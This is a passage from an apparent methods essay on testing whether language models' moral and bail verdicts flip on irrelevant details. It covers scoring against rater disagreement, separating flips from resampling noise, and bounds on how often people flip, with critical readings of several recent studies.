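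The main objection to the probabilistic score is that it seems to require unequal treatment. Suppose a court hears 100 pairs like the two burglary suspects, with the same 70–30 split of opinion on each. A judge refuses bail to all the childless men, then draws lots among the fathers and releases 30 of them. She flips on 30 percent of the pairs, which matches the crowd. Yet nothing that she or anyone else considers relevant separates the 30 fathers she released from the 70 she kept in jail. She treats like cases differently, which is the fault invariance tests are meant to find.

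If the raters' views are settled, none of them wants her to release thirty fathers either. Seventy want no father released on account of a child, and thirty want all of them released. A model that flips with probability $\varphi$ has an expected disagreement of $\varphi(1-c) + (1-\varphi)c$, which is the plain distance in the table above. By this two-sided score, matching the raters' proportions is worse than following their majority, since the expected disagreement is 0.42 at $\varphi = 0.3$ and 0.30 for a model that always keeps its verdict.

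Drawing lots is a fair way to divide something scarce, such as a ventilator, among people with equal claims. One father's release takes nothing from another, so that doesn't justify the lottery as a way of giving the minority its fair share of the outcomes. Courts that assign cases at random do something similar, since if three judges in ten would release a father, 30 percent of fathers go home. But differences between judges are widely seen as a defect, and Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission partly to reduce them. Those judges could at least give reasons for their verdicts, unlike a judge who draws lots.

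The objection succeeds against acting at random, but the probabilistic score requires only an estimate. A judge can truthfully say that 30 people in 100 would release the father and still refuse bail in every such case. The tester should therefore ask the model for its verdicts, to score with the two-sided score, and separately for its estimate of the raters' split, to score with the probabilistic one. A good estimate should not excuse a flip, as the example of the prejudiced raters shows. A model may be accurate when it estimates that 5 percent of people want a longer sentence for a Black defendant, but it discriminates if it lengthens the sentence in 5 percent of cases.

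Current evidence suggests that describing a distribution and sampling from it are different tasks for language models. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30 percent. The outputs of five other families of instruction-tuned models also favoured particular numbers when the models were asked for random ones. On 100 opinion-poll questions, asking once for the whole distribution gave results much closer to the real poll than simulating 100 respondents did. The distances were 0.22 and 0.46 respectively, measured as half the Manhattan distance, which has a maximum of 1. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise finds that most general-purpose models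 are more accurate when they state a human distribution than when testers estimate it from the models' individual answers. Models built to imitate human behaviour tended to show the reverse.

This means the tester should ask for $\varphi$ instead of inferring it from repeated verdicts. Inference would also fail because random verdicts can match the raters' figure of 30 percent. A model that ignores the child and grants bail at random to 18.4 percent of all applicants gives the two men in a pair different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.184 × 0.816, or 30 percent, but its flips are only resampling noise. Such noise occurs in practice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models contradicted themselves on 4 to 13 percent of identical moral dilemmas.

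Developers may also remove the gap between the distribution a model states and the one it samples from. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) train a model to produce each answer as often as a stated distribution requires, by rewarding answers it gives too rarely and penalising those it gives too often. For a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, a small model gave heads a probability of 0.678 before training and 0.041 afterwards. For a question with two possible answers, they minimise $2(\varphi - c)^2$, where $\varphi$ is now the probability that the model acts in a certain way. This is twice the avoidable part of the probabilistic score, applied to the model's conduct. That aim suits simulating survey respondents, one of their intended uses, but it is wrong for a model that decides on bail.

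The drawback of separating the two tasks is that a model's estimate doesn't show how the model behaves. *Speak vs. Know* makes the related point that distance measures alone can favour a stated distribution that sampling the model would never produce. A developer who published only a good probabilistic score would be reporting an ability that doesn't affect the verdicts people receive.

### How closely models match human moral judgments

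The most direct comparison of models with a distribution of moral opinion concerns verdicts, not relevance. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with 51,776 judgments from commenters. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each dilemma so that models would be less likely to recognise it. Then they asked each model for a verdict on each dilemma as many times as commenters had judged it, and measured the difference between the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and the commenters' share.

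The gap averaged 0.25 over the dilemmas for the best single models, which were OpenAI's, and 0.22 for a panel of several models. It was small when commenters nearly agreed. It rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the panel when commenters split almost evenly, partly because models often gave one dominant answer. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high.

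An average gap of 0.25 can't by itself show that a model misjudges what most people think. If a model gives the same verdict every time, its gap on a dilemma is the share of commenters who disagree with it, so Russo's measure and the two-sided score coincide. The dilemmas divide almost equally into five bands of consensus, from 50–60 percent up to 90–100 percent. A model that always sided with the majority would therefore have a gap of about 0.45 in the most divided band and 0.05 in the most united one, or roughly 0.25 on average. That is no better than OpenAI's models, although its two-sided score would be perfect.

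Their results varied with temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's answers. GPT-4o-mini had a gap of 0.34 at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time, and 0.25 at temperature 1. All the models and panels they tested came closer to the commenters at the higher setting. The gap of 0.34 is above the floor of about 0.25, which shows that GPT-4o-mini went against the majority on some dilemmas. But part of the improvement at temperature 1 comes from answering at random, which brings the shares closer without making any single verdict more acceptable to the people reading it.

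Their remedy relies on randomness even more. For each answer, the program draws a set of values that commenters often invoke on the topic, such as loyalty or privacy, and tells the model to judge by them. The average gap falls from 22 to 8 percentage points, and on the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5. The 5-point gap looks too small, because with about 32 judgments per dilemma, even a model that knew the commenters' exact split and answered in those proportions would miss it by about 7 points by chance. Unless the divided dilemmas had many more commenters, something else must be lowering the gap. The like-cases objection also applies in full, because two people who describe the same quarrel could get opposite verdicts if the program drew different values for them.

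Russo and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their evaluation assumes people ask many times, when most see one reply. The published version, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), therefore adds a variant that merges several sets of values into one answer giving a range of reasonable views. This is close to stating the distribution instead of acting on it. A hundred participants each compared five merged answers with ordinary ones. They rated the merged answers 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale for reflecting several perspectives, and about equally clear and useful. They preferred the merged answers overall in 51.6 percent of comparisons. Russo and colleagues report this preference as significant, but with 500 comparisons it is less than one standard error from an even split, so there is little evidence that people preferred the merged answers.

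### One flip rate per rater

All the scores so far average over raters, so they can't show whether the same people lose every time. With disaggregated labels, the tester can compute a separate flip rate for each rater $j$, using only the pairs that she calls irrelevant:

$$r_j = \frac{\text{pairs that rater } j \text{ calls irrelevant and the model flips}}{\text{pairs that rater } j \text{ calls irrelevant}}$$

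Perspectivist work already commonly uses measures for individual annotators, as Xu and Jurgens describe, and LeWiDi scored predictions of named raters' answers in a separate track. In contrast, $r_j$ measures the model's own verdicts against a rater's standard, without predicting her answers.

With only the bail pair, a flip gives each of the 70 raters who call the child irrelevant a rate of 1, and the other 30 no rate. The measure is more useful with more pairs. Suppose a test set has five pairs like the bail pair, on which the same raters split 70–30, and five pairs about a ticking clock that everyone calls irrelevant. If the model flips on two of the bail pairs and none of the clock pairs, its rate is 20 percent for the 70 raters, who count all ten pairs, and 0 for the other 30, who count only the clock pairs. The average over raters is 14 percent, which matches neither group's rate, so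 the tester should report the spread.

Like the one-sided score, this rate is 0 for everyone if the model never changes its verdict. The tester can also calculate each rater's rate of missed changes, the share of pairs on which she wants a change and the model doesn't make one. In the example, Miriam and the other 29 want a change on all five bail pairs and get it on two, so their rate is 60 percent. The model serves these 30 raters worse than the other 70 on missed changes, though it serves them better on flips.

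If the tester has recorded raters' backgrounds, they can average the same rates within groups, such as carers and everyone else, and report the highest group rate beside the overall figure. This addresses Kang and Mussmann's worry that consensus weights give errors little weight where a minority disagrees. But the result then depends on smaller samples, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If eight groups all had a true flip rate of 15 percent and each estimate had a standard error of 5 points, the highest estimate would still average about 22 percent. The tester should publish each group's size and standard error, and check the group with the highest rate on new raters before drawing conclusions about it.

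Better predictions don't always narrow the gap between groups. Bisharat and colleagues tested this on a dataset of ironic and non-ironic texts that records the annotators' gender. A model trained to predict the distribution of labels matched both men's and women's judgments better than a model trained on majority labels, but the gap between the two groups stayed the same. They argue that this is because a shared model gives one distribution per text and can't weight men's and women's views differently.

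Verdicts are even less flexible. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large, want the verdict on a pair to change. If the model keeps its verdict, it disagrees with 80 percent of the first group, and if it flips, with 80 percent of the second. Over many such pairs, a model could lower its disagreement with both groups to 50 percent by flipping on every other pair, but it would then be drawing lots again. Training a model to improve the worst-served group's score would push it towards doing this. The score is therefore safer to report than to optimise, and a high disagreement rate for one group is a reason to examine the pairs behind it.

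## What distribution scoring does to flip rates

Scoring against the raters' distribution can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, with 100 raters for each pair. On 50 pairs nearly everyone calls the feature irrelevant, on 30 a clear majority does, and on 20 the raters divide almost evenly. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every rater who calls the feature relevant wants the verdict to change, and that every flip goes the way they want.

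| Pairs | $s$ | $c$ | Flips by model A | Flips by model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 6 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 15 |

The majority label is "irrelevant" on all 100 pairs, so the usual flip rate is 6 percent for model A and 15 percent for model B. Under the one-sided score, the total penalty is 6 × 0.98 = 5.88 for A and 15 × 0.55 = 8.25 for B. A model that flipped on every pair would have a penalty of 81, the sum of the irrelevance shares. Dividing by 81 gives 7.3 percent for A and 10.2 percent for B.

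Under the two-sided score, even a model that always follows the majority disagrees with 19 percent of raters on average, because 50 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.45 = 19. Model A adds 6 × 0.96 = 5.76 percentage points to this minimum, and model B adds 15 × 0.10 = 1.5.

| | Model A | Model B | A model that never flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate with majority labels | 6% | 15% | 0% |
| One-sided score | 7.3% | 10.2% | 0% |
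| Two-sided score | 24.8% | 20.5% | 19.0% |
| Excess over the floor | 5.8 points | 1.5 points | 0 |

Model B flips two and a half times as often as model A. The one-sided score penalizes each of A's flips 1.8 times as heavily as each of B's, which is not enough to offset B's larger number of flips. Under the two-sided score, each of A's flips adds 9.6 times as much penalty above the floor as each of B's, because 45 of 100 raters approve of each of B's flips and only two approve of each of A's. Even if B flipped on all 20 divided pairs, its excess over the floor would be only 2 points.

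The reversal depends on what the dissenting raters wanted. Suppose that only 15 of the 45 dissenters on the divided pairs wanted a new verdict, and the other 30 said that the feature should count but not enough to change the verdict. The irrelevance share is still 0.55, but each of B's flips now adds a penalty of 0.70 above the floor, for a total of 10.5 points, and A is ahead again. B keeps its lead only if the share of raters who wanted a new verdict on those pairs is above about 0.31. A tester who asked raters only whether the feature is relevant can't tell which model did better.

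B's lead is also uncertain because it depends on six flips by A. If the 100 pairs are a random sample of such pairs, the 4.3-point gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

A report on these models should give the flips in each band of agreement. A flipped on 6 of 50 pairs where 98 percent of raters called the feature irrelevant, and B flipped on 15 of 20 pairs where 55 percent called it irrelevant. Readers can then decide how much a flip against a narrow majority matters. The two-sided score should appear with its floor, since 20.5 percent looks terrible to a reader who doesn't know that the minimum is 19. Pairs that a legal rule settles belong in a separate table, where every flip counts in full. The report should also include results from sensitivity tests, since the model that never flips beats both A and B in every row of the table.

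### Flips that chance alone produces

These scores don't show whether model B responded to the feature or changed its verdict by chance. If a model refuses bail in 60 of 100 runs on the same application, two independent runs will differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 percent. A tester who compares one run on each version of a pair would record a flip almost half the time, even if the feature had no effect. For a model that refuses in 95 of 100 runs, the tester would record a flip 9.5 percent of the time.

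If model B's verdicts on each of the 20 divided pairs split 60–40 across repeated runs, resampling noise alone would produce about ten flips. The two-sided score penalizes each of these flips by only 0.10 above the floor. But an applicant who loses by chance has the same complaint as the fathers who stayed in jail because the judge drew lots. The report should therefore give a separate figure for resampling noise.

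Correcting the flip rate by subtracting a baseline works badly on close cases. The baseline is how often the verdict changes when the model judges the first version of each case twice. In the table, $p$ and $q$ are the shares of runs in which the model refuses bail on the first and second versions.

| $p$ | $q$ | Flip rate | Noise on the first version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 48% | 48% | 0 |
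| 0.60 | 0.40 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 44% | 48% | −4 points |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 27.5% | 9.5% | 18 points |

In the last three rows, the feature moves the share of refusals by 20 points, but the corrected flip rate ranges from −4 to 18. It is negative where the feature makes the model more decisive. The tester can avoid this by running both versions repeatedly and subtracting the average of the two noise rates:

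$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

The result is 0.04 in each of the last three rows, and it is zero only when the feature has no effect on the verdicts.

If a judge's answers vary from run to run, comparing its verdict on a noisy text with a single earlier verdict on the clean text leaves chance differences in the flip rate. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares language models with their own earlier verdicts on whether texts are biased, to separate the effect of noisy text from standing differences between judges. It treats the resulting flip rate as a measure of stability, not correctness.

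### Everyday dilemmas told in different ways

For their study of March 2026, van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured flips and resampling noise together on 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, rewrote each post in 11 ways, which fall into three families:

- Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one.
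- Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon.
- Persuasion cues added a line in which the narrator confessed or denied guilt, reported what other people thought, or mentioned that someone had behaved this way before.

Four models from 2024 and 2025 then made 129,156 judgments, each time choosing among five verdicts, such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault". Each model also judged the original post three times, and a flip was any verdict that differed from the model's most frequent verdict in those three runs.

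| Model | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Resampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that flips from surface edits fall within the noise, while point-of-view flips clearly exceed it. The point-of-view conclusion is safe, but the one about surface edits is doubtful because the noise and flip columns measure different things. Noise is the share of posts on which the three runs did not all agree, whereas a flip compares one new run with the most frequent of three verdicts. If a model switches between only two verdicts on a post, rerunning the unaltered text would produce between one third and two thirds as many flips as the noise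 figure. The 8.3 percent noise figure then corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 3 to 5.5 percent, so surface edits probably have a small effect. For GPT-4.1, the surface flip rate exceeds even the uncorrected noise figure.

Flips were most common where the model was unsure. To measure uncertainty, the researchers ran each model 15 times on 200 of the posts and computed the normalized entropy of its verdicts, which is 0 if all the verdicts are the same and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five options. The fitted probability of a flip was 15 to 25 percent at an entropy of about 0.05, and 35 to 55 percent at 0.4. Entropy and flips were positively correlated for every model, although the range of correlations is 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract and 0.23 to 0.49 in the results section.

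Verdicts that spread the blame or assigned none flipped most often. "No one at fault" flipped 54.0 percent of the time and "all at fault" 50.6 percent, compared with 29.8 percent for "self at fault" and 8.9 percent for "other at fault". Even though more than half of the original verdicts were "other at fault", these four rates are too high to average 12.4 percent, the paper's figure for all edits together. Another passage gives 30.2 percent for "no one at fault". Only the order of the four seems safe to use.

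*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates noise from real responses another way, by comparing each model's flip rate with its boundary mass, a measure of how undecided it is on the unaltered cases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were highly decisive on those cases but often reversed their judgments when a case gained emotional or consequentialist elements. Resampling noise can't explain most of those reversals. The paper presents them as a sign of contextual flexibility, but a tester who had labelled the added elements irrelevant would count them as errors.

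### Who certified that the edits were irrelevant

Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten Reddit posts. Both judged that all 100 preserved the core moral conflict, and 94 percent passed all five checks, which also covered unintended changes and the naturalness of the text. This is good evidence that Gemini rarely garbled a story. But a rewritten post can preserve the conflict and still contain a detail that ought to affect the verdict, and the reviewers did not say whether each edit should affect it.

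In one of the published surface edits, Gemini removed the opening sentence of a post about body image, in which the narrator gave her height, age and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Many readers would think her weight matters in a quarrel about body image, so if raters had judged this pair, its irrelevance share might have been well below 1.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva allow that a verdict that changes after a persuasion cue is added may be a reasonable response to new information, as when the narrator admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". In another case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which gives her severe anxiety. When Gemini replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models changed their verdict from "no one at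 fault" to "self at fault". Some people would say that his lack of doubt makes his conduct worse, and others that it is irrelevant. The 10.8 percent flip rate for persuasion cues therefore includes both reasonable changes and changes due to rhetoric, in unknown proportions.

They also concede that a change in point of view can subtly alter who seems responsible or how clearly the narrator's intentions come across, and that these changes can be morally relevant. Under distribution scoring, the excess over the floor would depend on how many raters thought so. If everyone thought the narrative voice irrelevant, all 24.3 points would count as excess. If 30 raters in 100 wanted a new verdict on every such pair, each flip would count as 0.4 above the floor, and the excess would be 9.7 points. Nobody in the study asked raters whether the change was relevant, so the true figure is unknown.

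Part of the point-of-view effect may also come from the instructions. According to one passage, the models received prompts tailored to each story's format, but according to another, the instructions were identical. Any difference could matter a lot, because these models were very sensitive to how the researchers asked for a verdict. On 100 unaltered texts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5 percent.

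The flips caused by moving the instructions are the clearest failures in the study. Hardly anyone could think that the position of the instructions affects who was at fault, so the irrelevance share would be close to 1, and distribution scoring would barely change those flip rates.

Dropping the instructions changed 55.0 percent of verdicts, but that figure is less reliable because the models answered in free text, which another language model sorted into the five verdicts. Two people who also sorted 100 answers agreed on only 66 percent.

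### Rewording a case and reversing its values

The Reddit posts on which a model's answers vary need not be the ones people disagree about. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared disagreement among physicians with variation in models' answers on 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. Twenty-five American physicians chose between the recommendations, and in 24 of the dilemmas no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same one. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and most gave the same answer nearly every time.

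A model's variability was almost unrelated to the physicians' disagreement, with a rank correlation that averaged −0.005 across models. There was little variability to correlate, and the physicians were a convenience sample recruited mainly through academic medical centres. Still, the result suggests that a tester can't use a model's variability to find the pairs on which people disagree.

Chandak and colleagues also tested three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for flips. In each case, they picked out the phrases that expressed a value, such as a patient's wish to avoid surgery, and had a language model reword them at five levels, from about 20 percent of the words to all of them. As a control, they reversed the meaning of the phrases, so that the patient wanted the opposite. Each model judged every version ten times.

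They count a run as a flip if it departs from the model's majority verdict on the original case. The flip delta is the flip rate minus the rate for reruns of the original, which was 3 percent. Reworded cases flipped less than 9 percent of the time at every level, so their flip delta was under 6 points. Reversing the values raised the flip rate to 23 percent, a flip delta of about 20 points.

The contrast between rewording and reversal is convincing, but the correction has a bias. The description suggests that the same ten reruns supplied both the majority verdict and the 3 percent, and a majority fits the runs it came from better than it fits new ones. For a case that the model truly splits 60–40, about 32 percent of the ten reruns would differ from their own majority on average, compared with about 44 percent of ten new runs of the identical text. The flip delta would then be about 12 points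 with no change to the case. The bias must be small on average here, because the models' verdicts rarely changed between reruns, but testers using the measure on close cases should compute the majority and the noise from separate runs.

After the values were reversed, the models changed their choice in 23 percent of runs and kept it in the other 77 percent. Whether that is too rigid depends on the change share, meaning the share of physicians who would have changed their recommendation. That share is unknown because the physicians judged only the original cases. The reversal therefore shows that the models respond to values, but not whether they respond enough.

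The results in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026) are far less reassuring. The study placed nine models in three simulated jobs, each with a choice to act or hold back. The model could stop a chemical spill against instructions in one job, recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer in another, and disclose details of a bank's data policy in the third. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times.

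At a single level of stakes, the share of runs in which a model took the action varied by up to 99 percentage points between wordings. For eight of the nine models, the gap exceeded 50 points at some level of stakes. Each share comes from 100 runs, so its standard error is at most 5 points, and chance can't account for gaps of that size.

To average over all the levels, Libert and colleagues compute the variance between the five wordings and subtract the part that chance would produce:

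$$\text{corrected variance} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat{p}_k - \bar{p})^2 \;-\; \frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}$$

Here $\hat{p}_k$ is the share of runs in which the model acts under wording $k$, $\bar{p}$ is the average over the $K$ wordings, and $n$ is the number of runs per wording. Suppose five wordings give shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which have a variance of 0.025. With 100 runs per wording, chance accounts for only 0.0024 of that variance, so nearly all of it comes from the wording. With 10 runs, chance accounts for 0.024, and the same five shares would be almost no evidence that wording matters. With only two wordings, the corrected variance estimates half of $(p-q)^2$.

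The 99 points and the 9 percent are compatible. Libert and colleagues report the worst of 15 combinations of scenario and stakes for each model, while Chandak and colleagues report an average over 50 cases. Libert's team also reworded entire scenarios instead of single phrases, and the models' verdicts were often split nearly evenly. In the bank scenario, six of the nine models had verdict shares so close to one half that two runs at the same stakes, each with a randomly chosen wording, would reach different verdicts more than 40 percent of the time.

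Three scenarios are too few to show how often such swings happen elsewhere, and the researchers themselves judged that the rewordings preserve everything relevant. Most people would probably agree, since the numbers and facts stay the same. These flips would therefore remain errors under any of the scores. Low flip rates are weaker evidence, because invariance tests are better at detecting failures than at showing success, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge about MORPH-1K.

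### Nudges in opposite directions

A model can look neutral on average and still respond unevenly when someone tries to influence it. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (February 2026), Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues tested this by asking each question three ways: plainly, with a cue favouring option A, and with the matching cue favouring option B. One task was to choose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. The others came from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices. The cues included a user's stated preference, a supposed survey result and a few examples of earlier choices.

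On average, a cue moved the share of runs in which a model chose an option by 15.0 percentage points on the saving task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. When the researchers reran the plain questions to measure resampling noise, the shares moved by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points. In an extreme example, DeepSeek V3.2 chose one age group 47 percent of the time on a set of BBQ questions. Adding a sentence about what a "helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour changed this to 2 or 95 percent, depending on the group it named.

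Blandfort and colleagues then looked at combinations of model, question type and cue where the model's choices without a cue were statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The two opposite cues had significantly unequal effects in 44.4 percent of these combinations on the saving task and 39.3 percent on BBQ, or 43.0 and 28.6 percent after correction for multiple tests. On DailyDilemmas, only 8.8 percent showed this pattern. On the saving task, 17.7 percent of the significant effects moved the model away from the option the cue favoured.

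A tester who adds a detail in only one direction can miss flips that the opposite detail would cause. A model might ignore a note that a defendant's neighbours like him but react strongly to a note that they don't. Backfiring also matters for distribution scoring, because raters who would let a survey result count in favour of the young do not approve of a model that reads the survey and then favours the old.

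People can disagree about which cues are relevant. Few would let a user's remark that a choice would make her "really happy" decide who lives. More might give weight to a survey, and a few examples of earlier choices could reasonably be read as instructions for the task. Blandfort and colleagues accept that responding to context can be appropriate when it contains credible evidence or reflects a user's real needs, but they leave open how to identify those cases. Collecting relevance judgments from a panel would be one way to start.

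### How often people flip

A model that flips on 15 percent of pairs may be either more consistent or less consistent than the people it advises. It is hard to tell which, because many experiments show each version of a case to different people. Suppose that 60 percent of one group would refuse bail to the childless burglary suspect and 55 percent of another group would refuse it to the father. The 5-point difference doesn't show how many people would change their verdict if they judged both cases.

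At one extreme, everyone who would release the childless man would also release the father, and 5 people in 100 would switch from refusal to release. At the other, all 40 who would release the childless man would jail the father, and 45 of the 60 who would jail the childless man would release the father. In that case 85 people in 100 flip, and the totals are still 60 and 55 percent. In general, if $p$ and $q$ are the shares who refuse bail in the two versions, then

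$$|p-q| \;\le\; \text{share of people who flip} \;\le\; \min(p+q,\; 2-p-q)$$

The underlying limits are called Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and statisticians use them to study how many people a treatment harms. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives the bounds for changes in one direction. In the bail example, between 5 and 45 percent of people would switch from refusal to release. The total share who flip is twice that figure minus 5 points, which is again 5 to 85 percent.

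*Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) proves that the bounds for two yes-or-no outcomes are sharp, meaning that the two percentages alone can't support narrower ones. Randomly assigning people to versions doesn't help either, because nobody's answer to the other version is recorded. The same problem arises when companies test a website change on some of their users. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a change with zero average effect can still harm a sizable group if it benefits others.

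The bounds show that the recidivism survey by Nguyen and colleagues provides little information about flips. In the survey, 54.0 percent of ratings were "fair" without the defendants' ages and 58.5 percent with them. Even if these figures were exact, showing the ages could have changed anywhere from 4.5 to 87.5 percent of the ratings. The extremes require very unusual patterns of opinion, so the true figure probably lies well inside the range, but the data don't determine where.

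Information about the raters can narrow the range of possible flip rates. Suppose half of the people in the bail example are strict and half are lenient. The strict half refuse bail to the childless man 90 percent of the time and to the father 85 percent of the time, while the lenient half refuse 30 and 25 percent of the time. The overall refusal rates are still 60 and 55 percent. But at most 25 percent of the strict half and 55 percent of the lenient half can flip, so the upper bound for the whole group falls from 85 to 40 percent.

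The better remedy is to show both versions to the same people, some days apart and mixed in with other cases, so that they are less likely to notice the changed feature. The tester should also repeat some cases unchanged, because people, like models, sometimes answer the same case differently, as the kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues showed. For a fair comparison, the tester should subtract the flip rate on unchanged cases from the flip rate on changed cases, for both the people and the model.

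Even a perfect measurement of human flips would not replace the relevance labels. A person may sincerely say that a defendant's looks should make no difference and still treat a better-looking defendant more leniently when she judges each case separately. Her relevance judgment is the standard she accepts, and her flips show how well she meets it. A model that flips as often as she does matches her behaviour, including the flips she would call mistakes.

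### Correcting a headline score for disagreement

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) is a precedent for adjusting a headline score because raters disagree and sometimes contradict themselves. It studied classifiers for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, which scored up to 0.95 on ROC AUC. This is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The high scores made the problem look nearly solved because they treated the merged label as the truth, but users who disagree with that label will also disagree with a classifier that reproduces it.

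The method uses each rater's primary label, the answer she would give most often if she labelled the same item many times. If a dataset includes repeated questions, the researchers use the repeats to estimate how often an answer departs from the rater's primary label. Otherwise, they approximate this from the pattern of all the raters' answers. They then remove the estimated departures from the observed labels and compare the classifier's decision with each rater's primary label.

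A simplified version for two possible answers shows how the removal works. Let $\hat{c}$ be the observed share who want the verdict to change and $e$ the chance that a rater answers against her usual view. Then the share whose usual view is that it should change is

$$c = \frac{\hat{c} - e}{1 - 2e}$$

With $e$ at 14 percent, as in the earlier example of wavering raters, an observed 35.6 percent turns back into 0.216/0.72, or 30 percent.

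On the toxicity task, Gordon and colleagues found that even an oracle, a hypothetical classifier that matches every merged label, would score only 0.73 after the correction. Like the disagreement floor, this score shows how much disagreement remains when a classifier makes no mistakes by the usual standard. The correction made little difference on classic tasks such as recognising objects in images. They also anticipated the case for scoring verdicts separately from estimates. A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, so a model that predicts the split of opinion perfectly can still make decisions that many users reject.

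The same correction applies to the 100 pairs. If raters answer against their usual view 14 percent of the time on the 50 pairs where opinion is divided, and almost never on the others, the change shares of 0.30 and 0.45 become 0.22 and 0.43, and the floor falls from 19 to about 16 percent. Model B's excess rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points, while A's stays at 5.8, so the order of the two models doesn't change. The correction shouldn't use one value of $e$ for every pair, because people seldom waver on easy cases, and at 14 percent the corrected change share on the 50 easy pairs would be negative.

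The correction removes the raters' noise but not the model's. That is right for judging what users receive, because someone who asks a chatbot about bail usually gets one answer, not the most common of ten. The tester should score single runs if the product answers once, and use repeated runs to find out how much of the excess would remain if the model always gave its most frequent verdict.
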